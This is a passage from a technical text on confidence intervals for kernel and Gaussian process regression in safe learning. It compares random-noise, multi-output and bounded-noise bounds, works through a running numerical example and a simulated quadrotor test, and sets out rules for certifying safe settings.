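The margin at x = 0 lies in 0.99 ± 0.45, which confirms that the seed setting is safe. At x = 0.5 the interval is 0.87 ± 2.17, or −1.30 to 3.04, so the learner is not allowed to try that setting. The norm bound alone already limits the margin to between −1.5 and 1.5, so a good reading half a unit away has improved the worst case by only 0.2.

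The inequality is more conservative than this example requires. The noise never exceeds 0.1, so Z₁ cannot exceed 0.0995, but the inequality allows Z₁ to reach 0.30 because a sub-Gaussian variable with R = 0.1 can exceed 0.1.

### The choice of λ, and what R demands

A width factor is hard to interpret without knowing λ, because λ also changes σ. Recomputing the running example with other values of λ shows the trade-off between the width factor and σ.

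| λ | β | Half-width at x = 0 | Lower bound at x = 0 | Half-width at x = 0.5 | Lower bound at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 5.76 | −4.88 |
| 0.01 | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 2.17 | −1.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.26 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.35 | −0.91 |

At the measured setting, a small λ is best. Half a unit away, a larger λ gives a narrower interval, because R/√λ multiplies σ, and σ hardly depends on λ when λ is small. With λ = 1, the learner could not even certify its seed setting from the data.

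The table does not justify choosing a row after seeing the readings. Durand and colleagues prove a version in which λ may depend on past data, provided that it never falls below a floor λ₀ fixed beforehand. The log-determinant must then use λ₀, while the rest of the formula uses the current λ. This works because raising λ can only lower Zₙ, so an upper bound on Zₙ at λ₀ also holds at every larger λ.

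The intervals for all λ ≥ λ₀ are therefore correct on the same event. With λ₀ = 0.01, the learner could use λ = 0.01 near x = 0 and λ = 0.1 at x = 0.5, where the lower bound becomes −0.53, without increasing δ.

The formula also assumes that R is known. An upper limit on R is enough, but a loose one widens every interval. Durand and colleagues estimate the noise level from the residuals. The sub-Gaussian condition is too weak for this, because noise that satisfies it with R = 0.1 also satisfies it with R = 10, so R need not describe the actual noise. They add a condition on the squared noise, which Gaussian noise meets, and obtain intervals that hold with probability at least 1 − 4δ. If the learner starts with no upper limit on the noise, their estimate of that limit is infinite until the learner has collected enough readings. The method still needs a bound on ‖f‖.

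### Several outputs in one theorem

For m outputs, Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that the noise vector ε of each trial satisfies

E[exp(aᵀε)] ≤ exp(R²‖a‖²/2)

for every vector a of m numbers, given the past. With probability at least 1 − δ, they then bound the length of the error vector for all settings and rounds:

‖f(x) − μ(x)‖ ≤ β · √(largest eigenvalue of Γₙ(x)),

β = B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Gₙ/λ)).

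B now bounds the joint norm of f, Gₙ is the kernel matrix for all nm readings, and Γₙ(x) is the posterior covariance matrix. In the original notation, the denominator contains √η, where η is the ridge parameter (λ here). The paper's regret theorem and the last steps of the proof confirm this. Misreading √η as √n, where n is the number of outputs, would make the noise term twenty times too small with four outputs, R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

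The proof follows the scalar one with three changes. First, each bump has a direction, so S becomes Σᵢ Γ(·, xᵢ)εᵢ. Second, the test function g has m outputs, and each trial contributes the factor exp(εᵢᵀg(xᵢ)/R − ‖g(xᵢ)‖²/2), which includes the whole noise vector at once. Third, the last step uses the largest bump length over all unit directions instead of the length of a single bump, which gives the largest eigenvalue in the result.

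Processing the noise vector in one step allows the noise to be correlated across outputs. If we instead treated the output number as an extra input and fed the readings of one trial into the scalar proof one after another, the noise in output 2 would need mean zero even given the noise in output 1. A shared disturbance, such as a vibration that shifts two sensors equally, violates that condition. The vector condition allows it but requires a larger R. If each of m outputs receives the same disturbance with constant R₀, the vector condition holds with R = R₀√m.

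### Interval, ball and ellipsoid

The theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan puts the error vector inside a ball around the estimate. A safety test needs less than that, namely a lower bound on each margin, and the steps of their proof supply it directly. Take any direction c. The error in the weighted sum cᵀf(x) is

cᵀ(μ(x) − f(x)) = ⟨Γ(·, x)c, (V + λI)⁻¹(S − λf)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this into a factor that depends on x and c, equal to √(cᵀΓₙ(x)c/λ), and a factor that contains the noise and the true function, which is at most Zₙ + B√λ. Multiplying them gives

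|cᵀ(μ(x) − f(x))| ≤ β√(cᵀΓₙ(x)c).

The direction c appears only under the square root, so the same β holds for every direction on the same event, without dividing δ. Taking c to be the i-th standard basis vector gives the interval μ(x, i) ± βσ(x, i) for output i. If Γₙ(x) is invertible, the inequalities for all c together place the error vector e in the ellipsoid eᵀΓₙ(x)⁻¹e ≤ β². The ball in the theorem is the smallest ball centred at the origin that contains this ellipsoid.

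The difference matters when the learner knows one output much better than another. Suppose that two outputs have posterior variances 0.01 and 0.25 and no posterior correlation. The ball has radius 0.5β, so it gives both outputs a half-width of 0.5β, though 0.1β is enough for the first. With β = 5 and an estimated margin of 1 for the first output, the ellipsoid gives a lower bound of 0.5, and the learner accepts the setting. The ball gives −1.5, so the learner rejects a setting that the same proof shows to be safe. The ball's area is 0.79β², compared with 0.20β² for the box formed by the two separate half-widths and 0.16β² for the ellipse.

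The box is enough when the learner tests each margin separately. The ellipsoid is useful when a single requirement combines outputs. For example, if two motors lift a beam that must stay level, the learner has to check f₁ − f₂. If both posterior variances are 0.25 and the posterior correlation is 0.9, the half-width for this difference is β√(0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45) = 0.22β from the ellipsoid, compared with β from the box and 0.97β from the ball.

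Chowdhury and Gopalan improve on the alternative of adding up separate bounds for each output. That alternative gives a ball whose radius depends on the trace of Γₙ(x), the sum of its eigenvalues, instead of the largest eigenvalue. With variances 0.01 and 0.25, the radius is 0.51β using the trace and 0.50β using the largest eigenvalue. With m uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, the trace version is √m times as large. The choice makes no difference for margins tested separately, because both methods lead to the same diagonal entries of Γₙ(x).

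### Outputs that are whole curves

Some trials return a curve, such as the temperature in a building through a day. In May 2026, Wang and Jones, in their work on structured measurements, extended the theorem to outputs in any Hilbert space (a complete space with an inner product), including infinite-dimensional ones. The learner receives Af(x) plus noise, where f(x) is the output and A is a known linear measurement operator. The operator could keep the full curve, sample it at a few times or reduce it to a single average.

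Wang and Jones bound the error of the recorded quantity Af directly. They do not bound the error of the entire output first and then apply A, because that bound would include errors in directions that A discards. The recorded quantity has the kernel AΓ(x, x′)A*, where A* is the adjoint of A, the counterpart of a transposed matrix. The bound again equals β times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the new posterior covariance, where β has the same formula as before but uses the determinant of the new kernel. The proof repeats the steps of Chowdhury and Gopalan for the full output and then applies them to the function Af.

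In infinite dimensions, the determinant is a product over infinitely many eigenvalues. It is finite only if the kernel matrix is trace-class, meaning that its eigenvalues have a finite sum, so Wang and Jones require this. To compute β, they suggest keeping only the leading eigenvalues of a separable kernel. The omitted factors of the determinant all exceed 1, so the computed β is slightly too small. This is harmless in an optimisation experiment, but a safety proof would need an upper bound on the product of the omitted factors.

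Wang and Jones's algorithm maximises a weighted average of the curve and takes its uncertainty from the ball. The argument for a single direction also applies to this average and gives a half-width of β times the average's posterior standard deviation, which is never larger than the half-width from the ball. This would matter for constraints, which Wang and Jones leave to future work. If a building's temperature had to stay above a limit at each of the 96 quarter-hours of a day, the learner would have 96 margins, and the same β would be valid for all of them.

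### Joint or separate intervals

A β that covers every direction sounds like a bargain, but it can be larger than the learner needs. Take four unrelated outputs, each with norm 1 and a log-determinant of 9, and let R/√λ = 1 and δ = 0.1. Treating them separately means running the scalar theorem four times with δ/4 each:

β = 1 + √(2 log 40 + 9) = 5.05.

In the joint treatment with a diagonal kernel, the squared norms add up to 4 and the log-determinants to 36:

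β = 2 + √(2 log 10 + 36) = 8.37.

The posterior standard deviations are the same in both cases, so the joint intervals are 66 per cent wider. The gap grows with the number of outputs.

| Outputs m | β, separate with δ/m each | β, joint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 8.37 |
| 16 | 5.38 | 16.19 |
| 100 | 5.78 | 40.08 |

Dividing δ among the outputs widens each interval only slightly because δ enters through a logarithm, whereas both terms of the joint β grow roughly like √m. In return for the extra width, the joint theorem bounds all combinations of outputs. If the four outputs have the same σ, the separate intervals bound the length of the error vector by 5.05σ√4 = 10.1σ, while the joint theorem bounds it by 8.37σ. But a learner that checks each margin against zero doesn't need bounds on combinations, and it should treat unrelated outputs separately.

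### What correlation does to the width

Correlation shrinks the joint determinant. For a separable kernel k(x, x′)M with eigenvalues ξ₁, …, ξₘ of M, the log-determinant splits into a sum:

log det(I + Gₙ/λ) = Σᵢ log det(I + ξᵢKₙ/λ).

Chowdhury and Gopalan turn this into a bound on the joint information gain. Their matrix ωI + (1 − ω)J/m has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and m − 1 equal to ω. As the outputs become more alike, ω falls to zero and m − 1 of the m terms disappear. They conclude that similar objectives can be learned much faster together than separately. Part of the reduction comes from scaling, though, because the diagonal entries of their matrix also fall from 1 to 1/m as ω goes to zero.

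To remove the effect of scale, we set the diagonal entries of M to 1 and all other entries to ρ. The eigenvalues are then 1 + (m − 1)ρ, with multiplicity 1, and 1 − ρ, with multiplicity m − 1. For example, 81 trials at a single setting with λ = 0.01 give a log-determinant of 9 per output. We assume that the four outputs are identical, each with norm 1, which is the case most favourable to the joint treatment.

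| Assumed correlation ρ | Joint log-determinant | Joint norm | Joint β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 2.00 | 8.37 |
| 0.5 | 34.8 | 1.26 | 7.55 |
| 0.9 | 30.4 | 1.04 | 6.96 |
| 0.99 | 23.6 | 1.00 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 1.00 | 4.87 |

Even at ρ = 0.99, the joint β exceeds the 5.05 of the separate intervals, while the joint σ at the measured setting is only half a per cent smaller. So when every trial returns every output, modelling the correlation gives wider intervals than ignoring it, even when the correlation is strong and correctly specified. The separate intervals also do not require the matrix M, so a wrong guess about the correlation cannot invalidate them.

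The case for the joint model is stronger when some outputs lack readings. In the earlier example of the simulator and the machine, with identical margins of norm 1, ρ = 0.9 and a simulator reading of 1, the interval for the machine's margin had a half-width of 0.45 without noise. If the simulator's readings contain noise with R = 0.1, one reading with λ = 0.01 gives β = 4.06 and a half-width of 1.81, so the interval is almost uninformative. With a hundred simulator readings at the same setting, the half-width grows to 2.07, because each reading raises the determinant, and therefore β, while σ for the machine cannot fall below 0.436.

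Raising the ridge parameter to λ = 1 shrinks the noise term by a factor of more than ten, and the hundred readings then give a half-width of 0.59. The estimate for the machine is 0.89, so the lower bound is 0.30 and the setting passes the test. Although λ looks like a technical detail in the theorem, it can determine whether transfer from a simulator works at all.

### One measured output per trial

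The theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan requires a complete vector of readings from each trial. For the learner of Sessa and colleagues, which measures only one, the scalar theorem still provides an interval, with the output's number as an extra input. The norm bound is then their joint one for N outputs, B√(N(1 + bε²)), where b sets the assumed similarity and εB limits each output's distance from the average. With noise constant R = 1, this gives what they call the naive width factor,

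β = B√(N(1 + bε²)) + √((2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Kₙ/λ))/λ).

Sessa and colleagues show that this naive factor is √N times too large both at b = 0 and as b grows without limit. At b = 0 the outputs are unrelated and the separate intervals are valid, but the naive factor includes the norms and information gains of all N outputs. Their own factor is the smallest of the naive factor, one designed for small b and one designed for large b, which removes the excess at both extremes. The resulting intervals hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ for all outputs, settings and rounds.

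The formula for small b has the noise term

√(2(1 + bN)(γ + log(N/δ))/λ),

where γ is the information gain of a single output, with the factor of one half. At b = 0 the whole factor is the one for separate intervals with δ/N each. The term 1 + bN grows quickly, however. For 20 outputs it reaches 21 at b = 1, where the correlation between outputs is still only 0.05, so this formula is useful mainly for outputs that the model treats as almost unrelated.

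For an example with large b, take 20 outputs with B = 1, ε = 0.4, λ = 1 and b = 180, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. The naive factor and the formula for large b have the same noise term, but after four readings the norm term is 24.4 in the naive factor and 8.3 in the formula for large b. The formula's norm term includes a part that grows with the square of the number of readings, so the naive factor is smaller again from the 181st reading onwards, or about nine readings per output. The √N gain for large b is therefore limited to small data sets, although Sessa and colleagues mention a tighter version that depends on the data.

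In experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the improved intervals led to clearly better decisions than the naive ones, on synthetic functions and on a drug-discovery data set whose five outputs measure how strongly a peptide binds to five variants of an immune protein. The learner also did better than one that treated the outputs independently. The experiments measured how quickly the learner found good settings, not how often an interval failed to contain the true value. Sessa and colleagues chose b by trying several values and keeping the best, which a safe learner cannot do because each try could include an unsafe trial.

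A learner with complete readings can also take the smallest of several valid widths. It can compute the joint interval with δ/2 and separate intervals with δ/(2m) each, then test every margin with the higher of the two lower bounds. In the example with four outputs, this raises the separate β only slightly, from 5.05 to 5.21, and may let the learner benefit from a correlation. The guarantee then depends on both the joint and the separate norm bounds.

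## Intervals when the noise is only known to be bounded

All the intervals for random noise require each error to have mean zero given everything that happened before its trial. Real disturbances often violate this. A sensor that reads 0.1 too high produces errors with mean 0.1. A gust of wind that lasts through several trials makes each error a good predictor of the next, and an opponent who watches the learner could choose the errors to mislead it. Raising R does not help, because if the mean is positive then, whatever R is, E[exp(sε)] exceeds exp(s²R²/2) for small enough positive s.

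Suppose that the true margin at x = 0 in the running example is 1, that the sensor always reads 1.1, and that the learner keeps measuring there with λ = 0.01. As readings accumulate, the estimate settles near 1.1 and the half-width shrinks, so from the 26th reading onwards the interval no longer contains the true value. After a thousand readings, the interval is 1.10 ± 0.02.

The alternative is to assume only that no error exceeds a known size D, which is 0.1 in the running example. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, point out that such noise can have any distribution or even be a constant bias. If ‖f‖ ≤ B and no error exceeds D, the resulting interval contains the true value with certainty, so there is no δ to divide among outputs or rounds. This holds for every sequence of errors within that limit, so it doesn't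 matter how the learner used earlier readings to pick its settings. The learner can also discard readings to save computing time, which Lahr and colleagues note is not possible with the random-noise bounds.

### The worst case as an optimisation problem

In March 2026, Lahr and colleagues showed how to compute the narrowest such interval for functions with several outputs. Each of the n readings has the form yᵢ = aᵢᵀf(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the known vector aᵢ picks out one output or a weighted sum of outputs. Let ε be the column of all n errors. The noise assumption is a list of limits

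εᵀPⱼε ≤ Dⱼ², for j = 1, …, p,

with known positive semidefinite matrices Pⱼ. Each limit confines the errors to an ellipsoid, which may be unbounded in some directions, but the sum of the Pⱼ must be positive definite so that the limits together bound every error. If Pⱼ has a single 1 in position j of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the limit is |εⱼ| ≤ Dⱼ for one reading. If there is only one limit and its matrix is the identity, it bounds the noise energy, which is the sum of the squared errors. A limit can also tie together the errors of two outputs in the same trial, as when one gust disturbs both.

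For a setting x and a direction c, the worst case is the largest value of cᵀf(x) over all functions f in the RKHS and all error columns ε that satisfy

aᵢᵀf(xᵢ) + εᵢ = yᵢ for every reading, εᵀPⱼε ≤ Dⱼ² for every j, and ‖f‖ ≤ B.

The true function and the true errors meet these conditions, so the true value cannot exceed this maximum. No smaller number is a valid upper bound, because some function that fits everything the learner knows would exceed it. For the lower end of the interval, we solve the same problem with −c and change the sign of the answer.

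With one reading we can do this by hand. In the running example, the reading of 1 at x = 0 puts f(0) between 0.9 and 1.1. Among functions with f(0) = 0.9 and norm at most 1.5, the smallest possible value at x = 0.5 is

0.9 · 0.88 − √(1 − 0.88²) · √(1.5² − 0.9²) = 0.23,

and a larger f(0) only raises it. So the setting x = 0.5 is safe.

With more readings and outputs we need a computer, but the RKHS may have infinitely many dimensions. We can reduce the problem to finitely many because it depends only on the norm of f and its values at the n measured settings and at x. Any part of f orthogonal to the kernel functions at these n + 1 settings adds to the norm without changing those values, so we can drop it. This leaves at most m(n + 1) coordinates for m outputs. The quantity to maximise is linear in these coordinates, and every constraint is a convex quadratic, so standard solvers can find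 the global maximum.

### The dual problem is a Gaussian process interval

Lahr and colleagues then take the Lagrangian dual, which replaces the separate constraints by a weighted sum of them. Give the norm constraint a weight ν₀ > 0 and the j-th noise constraint a weight νⱼ > 0, and write λⱼ = ν₀/νⱼ. Adding the weighted constraints and dividing by ν₀ gives

‖f‖² + Σⱼ εᵀPⱼε/λⱼ ≤ B² + Σⱼ Dⱼ²/λⱼ.

Every pair of f and ε that meets the separate constraints also meets the combined constraint, so the maximum under the combined constraint is at least as large as the true worst case for any choice of the λⱼ.

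The combined problem has a closed solution because its left side is familiar. When each reading has its own limit and all the λⱼ are equal, it is the objective of kernel ridge regression divided by λ. It is smallest at the posterior mean and grows quadratically away from it. In general, the matrix Λ = (Σⱼ Pⱼ/λⱼ)⁻¹ takes the place of λI in the regression formulas. With G for the kernel matrix of the readings, the smallest value of the left side is yᵀ(G + Λ)⁻¹y. Subtracting this from the right side leaves

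β² = B² + Σⱼ Dⱼ²/λⱼ − yᵀ(G + Λ)⁻¹y,

which limits how far f can be from the posterior mean. The largest value of cᵀf(x) under the combined constraint is then

cᵀμ(x) + β√(cᵀΓₙ(x)c),

where Γₙ(x) is the posterior covariance matrix computed with Λ. This has exactly the form of the random-noise interval. The λⱼ, for which the paper writes σⱼ² and calls the σⱼ noise parameters, are free numbers that the user may choose, and they need not describe the noise.

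The first two terms of β² are the amounts the assumptions allow for the function and the noise, and the third is the part of that allowance used up in fitting the readings. If the readings are large, a function needs much of its permitted norm to fit them and has less left to vary elsewhere. The width factor for random noise has no such term, so it does not depend on the values of the readings.

In the running example with λ = 0.01,

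β = √(2.25 + 0.01/0.01 − 1/1.01) = 1.50,

compared with 4.54 for random noise.

The theorem's second claim is that the smallest upper bound over all positive λⱼ equals the worst case. This follows from strong duality for convex problems and requires the true function and errors to lie strictly within their limits. The next table compares the lower bounds in the running example.

| Setting x | Random noise, λ = 0.01 | Bounded noise, λ = 0.01 | Bounded noise, best λ | Best λ |
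|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.90 | approaches 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.032 |
| 1 | −3.02 | −0.60 | −0.41 | 0.055 |

At x = 0.5, the best λ gives the same 0.23 as the hand calculation. Even a fixed λ = 0.01 is enough to declare this setting safe, whereas the random-noise interval was not. The best λ varies between settings, and generally also between the upper and lower ends of one interval, so the tightest interval need not be centred on any single estimate.

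The third claim concerns the search for the best λⱼ. The upper bound is an invex function of the noise parameters, meaning that every point where its gradient vanishes is a global minimum. All differentiable convex functions have this property, but so do some others. For t > 0, the function (log t)² bends downwards beyond t = e and so is not convex, yet its only stationary point, t = 1, is its minimum. It is the convex function u² with u = log t. Lahr and colleagues' argument is similar: the dual is convex in the weights ν₀, …, νₚ, and changing variables to the noise parameters can destroy convexity but cannot create false minima. (Readers who check the proof should use the longer version in the appendix, as the short one leaves out the term in y when it computes the best ν₀.)

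Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck at a poor stationary point, but a stationary point may not exist. At x = 0 in the table, the bound keeps improving as λ approaches zero but never reaches 0.90. In other cases, some λⱼ should go to infinity, which removes the corresponding noise limit from the calculation. If each reading has its own noise limit, the regression then ignores the corresponding reading.

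### An ellipsoid for all outputs

For any fixed λⱼ, the bound holds in every direction c with the same β. If Γₙ(x) is invertible, setting c = Γₙ(x)⁻¹(f(x) − μ(x)) gives the same ellipsoid around μ(x) as in the random-noise case, but with no probability of failure. Each choice of the λⱼ gives a different ellipsoid, and f(x) lies in all of them. An ellipsoid tuned for the upper end of one output may be loose for another, so a learner that tests margins separately can get tighter bounds by tuning the λⱼ for each margin.

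When the noise was random, a single norm bound on the whole vector worked poorly for unrelated outputs. Lahr and colleagues extend the theorem to avoid this by giving each output its own scalar kernel and norm bound, with one more free weight per output. The noise limits may still connect the outputs. Measuring one output still helps with another if the same disturbance affects both, because a large error in the first may mean that the error in the second must be small.

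### Earlier bounds as special or looser cases

In *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020) prove that, without noise, the worst-case error at x is at most σ(x)√(B² − ‖s‖²), where s is the function of smallest norm through the data and σ is computed with λ = 0. The 2026 theorem reduces to this bound when every Dⱼ is zero and the λⱼ approach zero.

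For noisy data, Maddalena and colleagues add separate bounds on the interpolation error, the noise, and the gap between the interpolant and the ridge estimate. This works well with the single reading of the running example, giving a lower bound of 0.21 at x = 0.5. But the interval can widen when a new reading is close to an old one. The noise term is D times the sum of the absolute interpolation weights, and these weights become large because the interpolant extends the line through two nearby noisy points. With one reading at x = 0, the noise term is 0.09. A second reading at x = 0.1 makes the weights −3.6 and 4.5 and raises the noise term to 0.81, which is more than the interval's entire half-width of 0.66 before that reading.

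Maddalena and colleagues acknowledge that new data may not shrink their bounds everywhere, and suggest keeping the intersection of the old and new intervals. They also advise spreading the readings evenly. In a two-dimensional test with 625 readings, their average error bound was 2.10 when the readings were on a regular grid and 3.60 when they were at random locations. A safe learner cannot easily follow this advice because it starts from a few seed settings and has to work outwards from them.

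*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) keeps the ridge parameter in the weights, which generally makes the bound smaller. With λ = 0.01, the noise term for the two nearby readings is 0.27 instead of 0.81. But the bound still adds the worst interpolation error to the worst noise error, even when no single function and noise sequence could produce both.

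Other closed-form bounds are the 2026 formula with the λⱼ fixed in advance. One by Hashimoto and colleagues, which Maddalena and colleagues used for comparison, sets every λⱼ to D², the choice that gave β = 1.50 above. This adds 1 to β² for each reading, so repeated readings can make the interval much wider. If the learner in the running example reads exactly 1 a hundred times at x = 0, the half-width at x = 0.5 increases from 0.72 to 4.73. Setting λⱼ = nD², as a later paper does, brings it back to 0.72.

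Two earlier results give the exact worst case for one output. Scharnhorst and colleagues assume that each error has its own limit. They prove that an additional reading never widens the interval, and that the interval at a measured setting is never wider than 2D. Their dual problem is not smooth because it contains absolute values, so they solve it by alternating between two simpler problems. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, assume a single limit on the noise energy, which leaves only one noise parameter to search over. They model the noise as a fixed function of the setting, so their theorem does not allow two different readings at the same setting. The 2026 theorem allows such readings and covers both kinds of limit.

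### A quadrotor in the wind

Lahr and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The unknown function maps the quadrotor's tilt angle to two components of its acceleration, measured along axes fixed to the aircraft. They drew this function at random from a known RKHS and scaled it to have a norm of 1. With no data, the norm bound limits each component to between −10 and 10.

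Wind disturbs both components at once. Seen from the ground, the wind vector lies in an ellipse that extends 4.0 units horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The ellipse turns relative to the aircraft as the aircraft tilts, so each of the 100 or 1,000 measurements has its own noise ellipse. The methods of Scharnhorst and colleagues and of Reed and colleagues cannot use these ellipses. Instead, they used a uniform limit of 4.0 on every error and only the readings of the component being bounded.

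The comparison covered 50 tilt angles, with an upper and a lower bound for each component. In the table, an excess of 0 means the bound equals the exact worst case given the ellipses, and an excess of 1 means it is no better than having no data. "Dual descent" means 100 gradient steps on the new bound.

| Method | Noise limit | Excess, 100 points: average (largest) | Average seconds, 100 points | Excess, 1,000 points: average (largest) | Average seconds, 1,000 points |
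|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full convex solver | ellipses | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.66 | 0.00 (0.00) | 302.84 |
| Full convex solver | uniform | 0.22 (0.70) | 0.19 | 0.19 (0.62) | 34.19 |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | uniform | 0.22 (0.70) | 0.02 | 0.19 (0.62) | 2.68 |
| Reed and colleagues | uniform | 0.70 (2.09) | 0.01 | 0.71 (1.30) | 0.05 |
| Dual descent | ellipses | 0.00 (0.03) | 1.46 | 0.15 (0.39) | 5.10 |
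| Dual descent | uniform | 0.23 (0.70) | 0.76 | 0.37 (0.79) | 1.07 |

With 100 points, the new method finds the exact bound almost everywhere. Most of its advantage over the method of Scharnhorst and colleagues comes from how the noise is described. Their method is as tight as the full solver when both use the uniform limit, and it is much faster than dual descent. The closed-form bound of Reed and colleagues is the fastest to compute and the loosest. Its largest excess was 2.09, so at some angle it was worse than ignoring the data.

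With 1,000 points, 100 steps of gradient descent were not enough to converge, because more than 95 per cent of the best noise parameters were infinite and gradient descent can only approach infinity step by step. The average excess was 0.15 with the ellipses and 0.37 with the uniform limit, which is about twice the excess of the method of Scharnhorst and colleagues. These bounds are loose but still valid. Stopping a solver before it converges on the original maximisation would be dangerous, because it could return a value below the true worst case.

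The experiment measures tightness and speed under favourable conditions. The kernel, the norm and the noise ellipses were known exactly, and no learning algorithm had to choose the next input. Each gust was drawn independently with mean zero, so the simulation did not include the biased or correlated noise that motivates the method. The proof covers those cases, but no test shows how wide the intervals become.

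### Bounded or random noise

An interval that allows for a constant bias of 0.1 cannot shrink below ±0.1 if the readings at a setting are all the same. The random-noise interval can, because it is based on the assumption that there is no such bias. In the example at the start of this section, it became narrower than ±0.1 at the 26th reading, which is also when it stopped containing the true value.

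Lahr and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval in 2025 on random single-output functions. The errors were independent, with mean zero and size at most 0.01, so both kinds were valid. The random-noise intervals had a confidence level of 99 per cent. With few readings, the intervals for energy-bounded noise were much narrower. As the number of readings grew towards 1,000, they stopped narrowing, while the random-noise intervals kept shrinking and eventually became narrower. Safe tuning usually involves only a few costly trials, which favours the bounded-noise intervals.

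The levelling off in that experiment is partly due to the energy limit. If the errors at one setting are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the half-width levels off at about 0.08 with a limit on energy alone. A separate limit on each error gives a much narrower interval, because a reading near the top of the noise range and another near the bottom together confine the true value to a small range. Its average half-width after 26 readings is 0.007, compared with 0.099 for the random-noise interval.

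This works only if the limit is accurate. If the errors never exceed 0.05 but the engineer sets D = 0.1 to be cautious, the half-width at that setting cannot fall below 0.05, however many readings the learner takes.

These intervals require a known noise bound D, but many kinds of noise have no natural limit. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the assumption can be restrictive and that planning for the worst case can make a controller too cautious. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.1, D would have to be about 0.33 to cover all of a hundred independent errors with 90 per cent probability, and the guarantee would again be only probabilistic. With D = 0.33, the best lower bound at x = 0.5 in the running example drops from 0.23 to −0.04, so the learner may no longer try that setting.

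Readings sometimes show that the noise limit D is too small. If the learner reads 1 and then 0.7 at the same setting, no true value is within 0.1 of both, and the formula for β² gives −0.97 with λ = 0.01. Scharnhorst and colleagues recommend increasing D when new readings contradict it, but this comes too late for trials the learner has already made. A constant bias of 0.15 at a single setting would never produce such a contradiction, so D may be too small even when no readings contradict it.

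The computation is easier to manage. The tightest interval requires an optimisation for every setting and every margin, but a safety test does not always need it. Any noise parameters give a valid bound, so the learner can start with fixed ones, which takes no more computation than ordinary Gaussian process regression, and optimise only if the lower bound is negative. It can stop optimising as soon as the bound reaches zero.

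## From intervals to a set of settings that may be tried

The learner has an interval for every output at every setting and needs a rule that turns these intervals into a list of permitted trials. After n rounds, the interval for output i at setting x runs from lₙ(x, i) to uₙ(x, i). Output 0 is performance, and outputs 1 to q are the safety margins.

### Two rules for certifying a setting

The direct rule reads the lower bounds at the setting itself. With S₀ for the seed set, the safe set after n rounds is

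Sₙ = S₀ ∪ {x : lₙ(x, i) ≥ 0 for every safety margin i}.

One negative lower bound is enough to exclude a setting, however good the other margins look. The performance interval plays no part.

In the running example, the learner has read a margin of 1 at x = 0, with λ = 0.01 and β = 4.54. With k for the kernel value k(x, 0), the rule requires

k/1.01 ≥ 4.54 · √(1 − k²/1.01),

which holds when k² is at least 0.964, or |x| ≤ 0.19. The learner may try any setting up to 0.19 away from the one it has measured.

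The other rule starts from settings that the learner has already certified. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that no margin changes by more than L times the distance d between two settings. A setting x joins Sₙ if, for every margin i, some setting z in Sₙ₋₁ satisfies

lₙ(z, i) − L · d(z, x) ≥ 0.

The setting z may differ from one margin to the next. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) used this rule for a single function in SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later work builds.

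For the squared exponential kernel of the running example, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the change in f is at most B times the distance, so L = 1.5 is valid without a new assumption. The lower bound at x = 0 is 0.54, so the Lipschitz rule reaches a distance of 0.54/1.5 = 0.36, almost twice as far as the direct rule. The direct rule reaches less far because σ grows roughly like the distance from the measured setting, and the rule multiplies that growth by all of β, including the part that allows for noise. Its lower bound therefore falls by about 4.5 per unit of distance. The Lipschitz rule allows for noise only once, at x = 0, and its lower bound then falls by 1.5 per unit.

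The order reverses if the engineer overestimates L as 3, because the Lipschitz rule then reaches only 0.18. If L is too small, the rule permits unsafe trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore prefer the direct rule in practice, since the kernel already encodes how smooth the function is. Sui and colleagues point out that a learner can also accept a setting if either rule certifies it. Combining the rules uses no more of δ, because both depend on the same intervals.

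Either rule reaches further with a better interval. If the learner assumes bounded noise, the direct rule reaches 0.59 from the same single reading with λ = 0.01, and 0.67 with the best λ.

### Intersecting the intervals over rounds

A new reading can make a lower bound fall. Suppose the true margin at x = 0 is 0.9, and the learner, having first read 1 there, measures again and reads 0.8. The estimate drops, β rises from 4.54 to 4.65, and the lower bound at x = 0.19 falls from 0.01 to −0.05. The direct rule would now forbid x = 0.19, which it had permitted one round earlier.

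The earlier certificate is still valid, because the machine has not changed and the probability statement covers all rounds at once. Whenever that statement holds, the true value lies in both the old interval and the new one, so the learner can keep the intersection of all intervals so far, again without changing δ. Lower bounds then never fall, upper bounds never rise, and the safe set never shrinks. For the seed settings, the intersection starts from [0, ∞) because the engineer knows they are safe.

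The convergence proofs need a safe set that never shrinks, but the safety proof does not. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not intersect the intervals in their practical version, where a setting can leave the safe set and return later. If the intersection becomes empty, the true value cannot lie in all the intervals, so either an assumption is false or the failure that the guarantee allows with probability δ has occurred.

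### The safety proof

Assume that every interval contains the true value, for all settings, margins and rounds. This has probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is by induction over rounds. In the first round the learner tries a seed setting, which is safe. Now suppose that the first n trials were safe, so that the machine is intact and the learner has its readings. Let x be any setting in Sₙ outside the seed set. Under the direct rule,

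0 ≤ lₙ(x, i) ≤ f(x, i) for every margin i,

so the next trial is safe too. Under the Lipschitz rule, each margin has a certified setting z with

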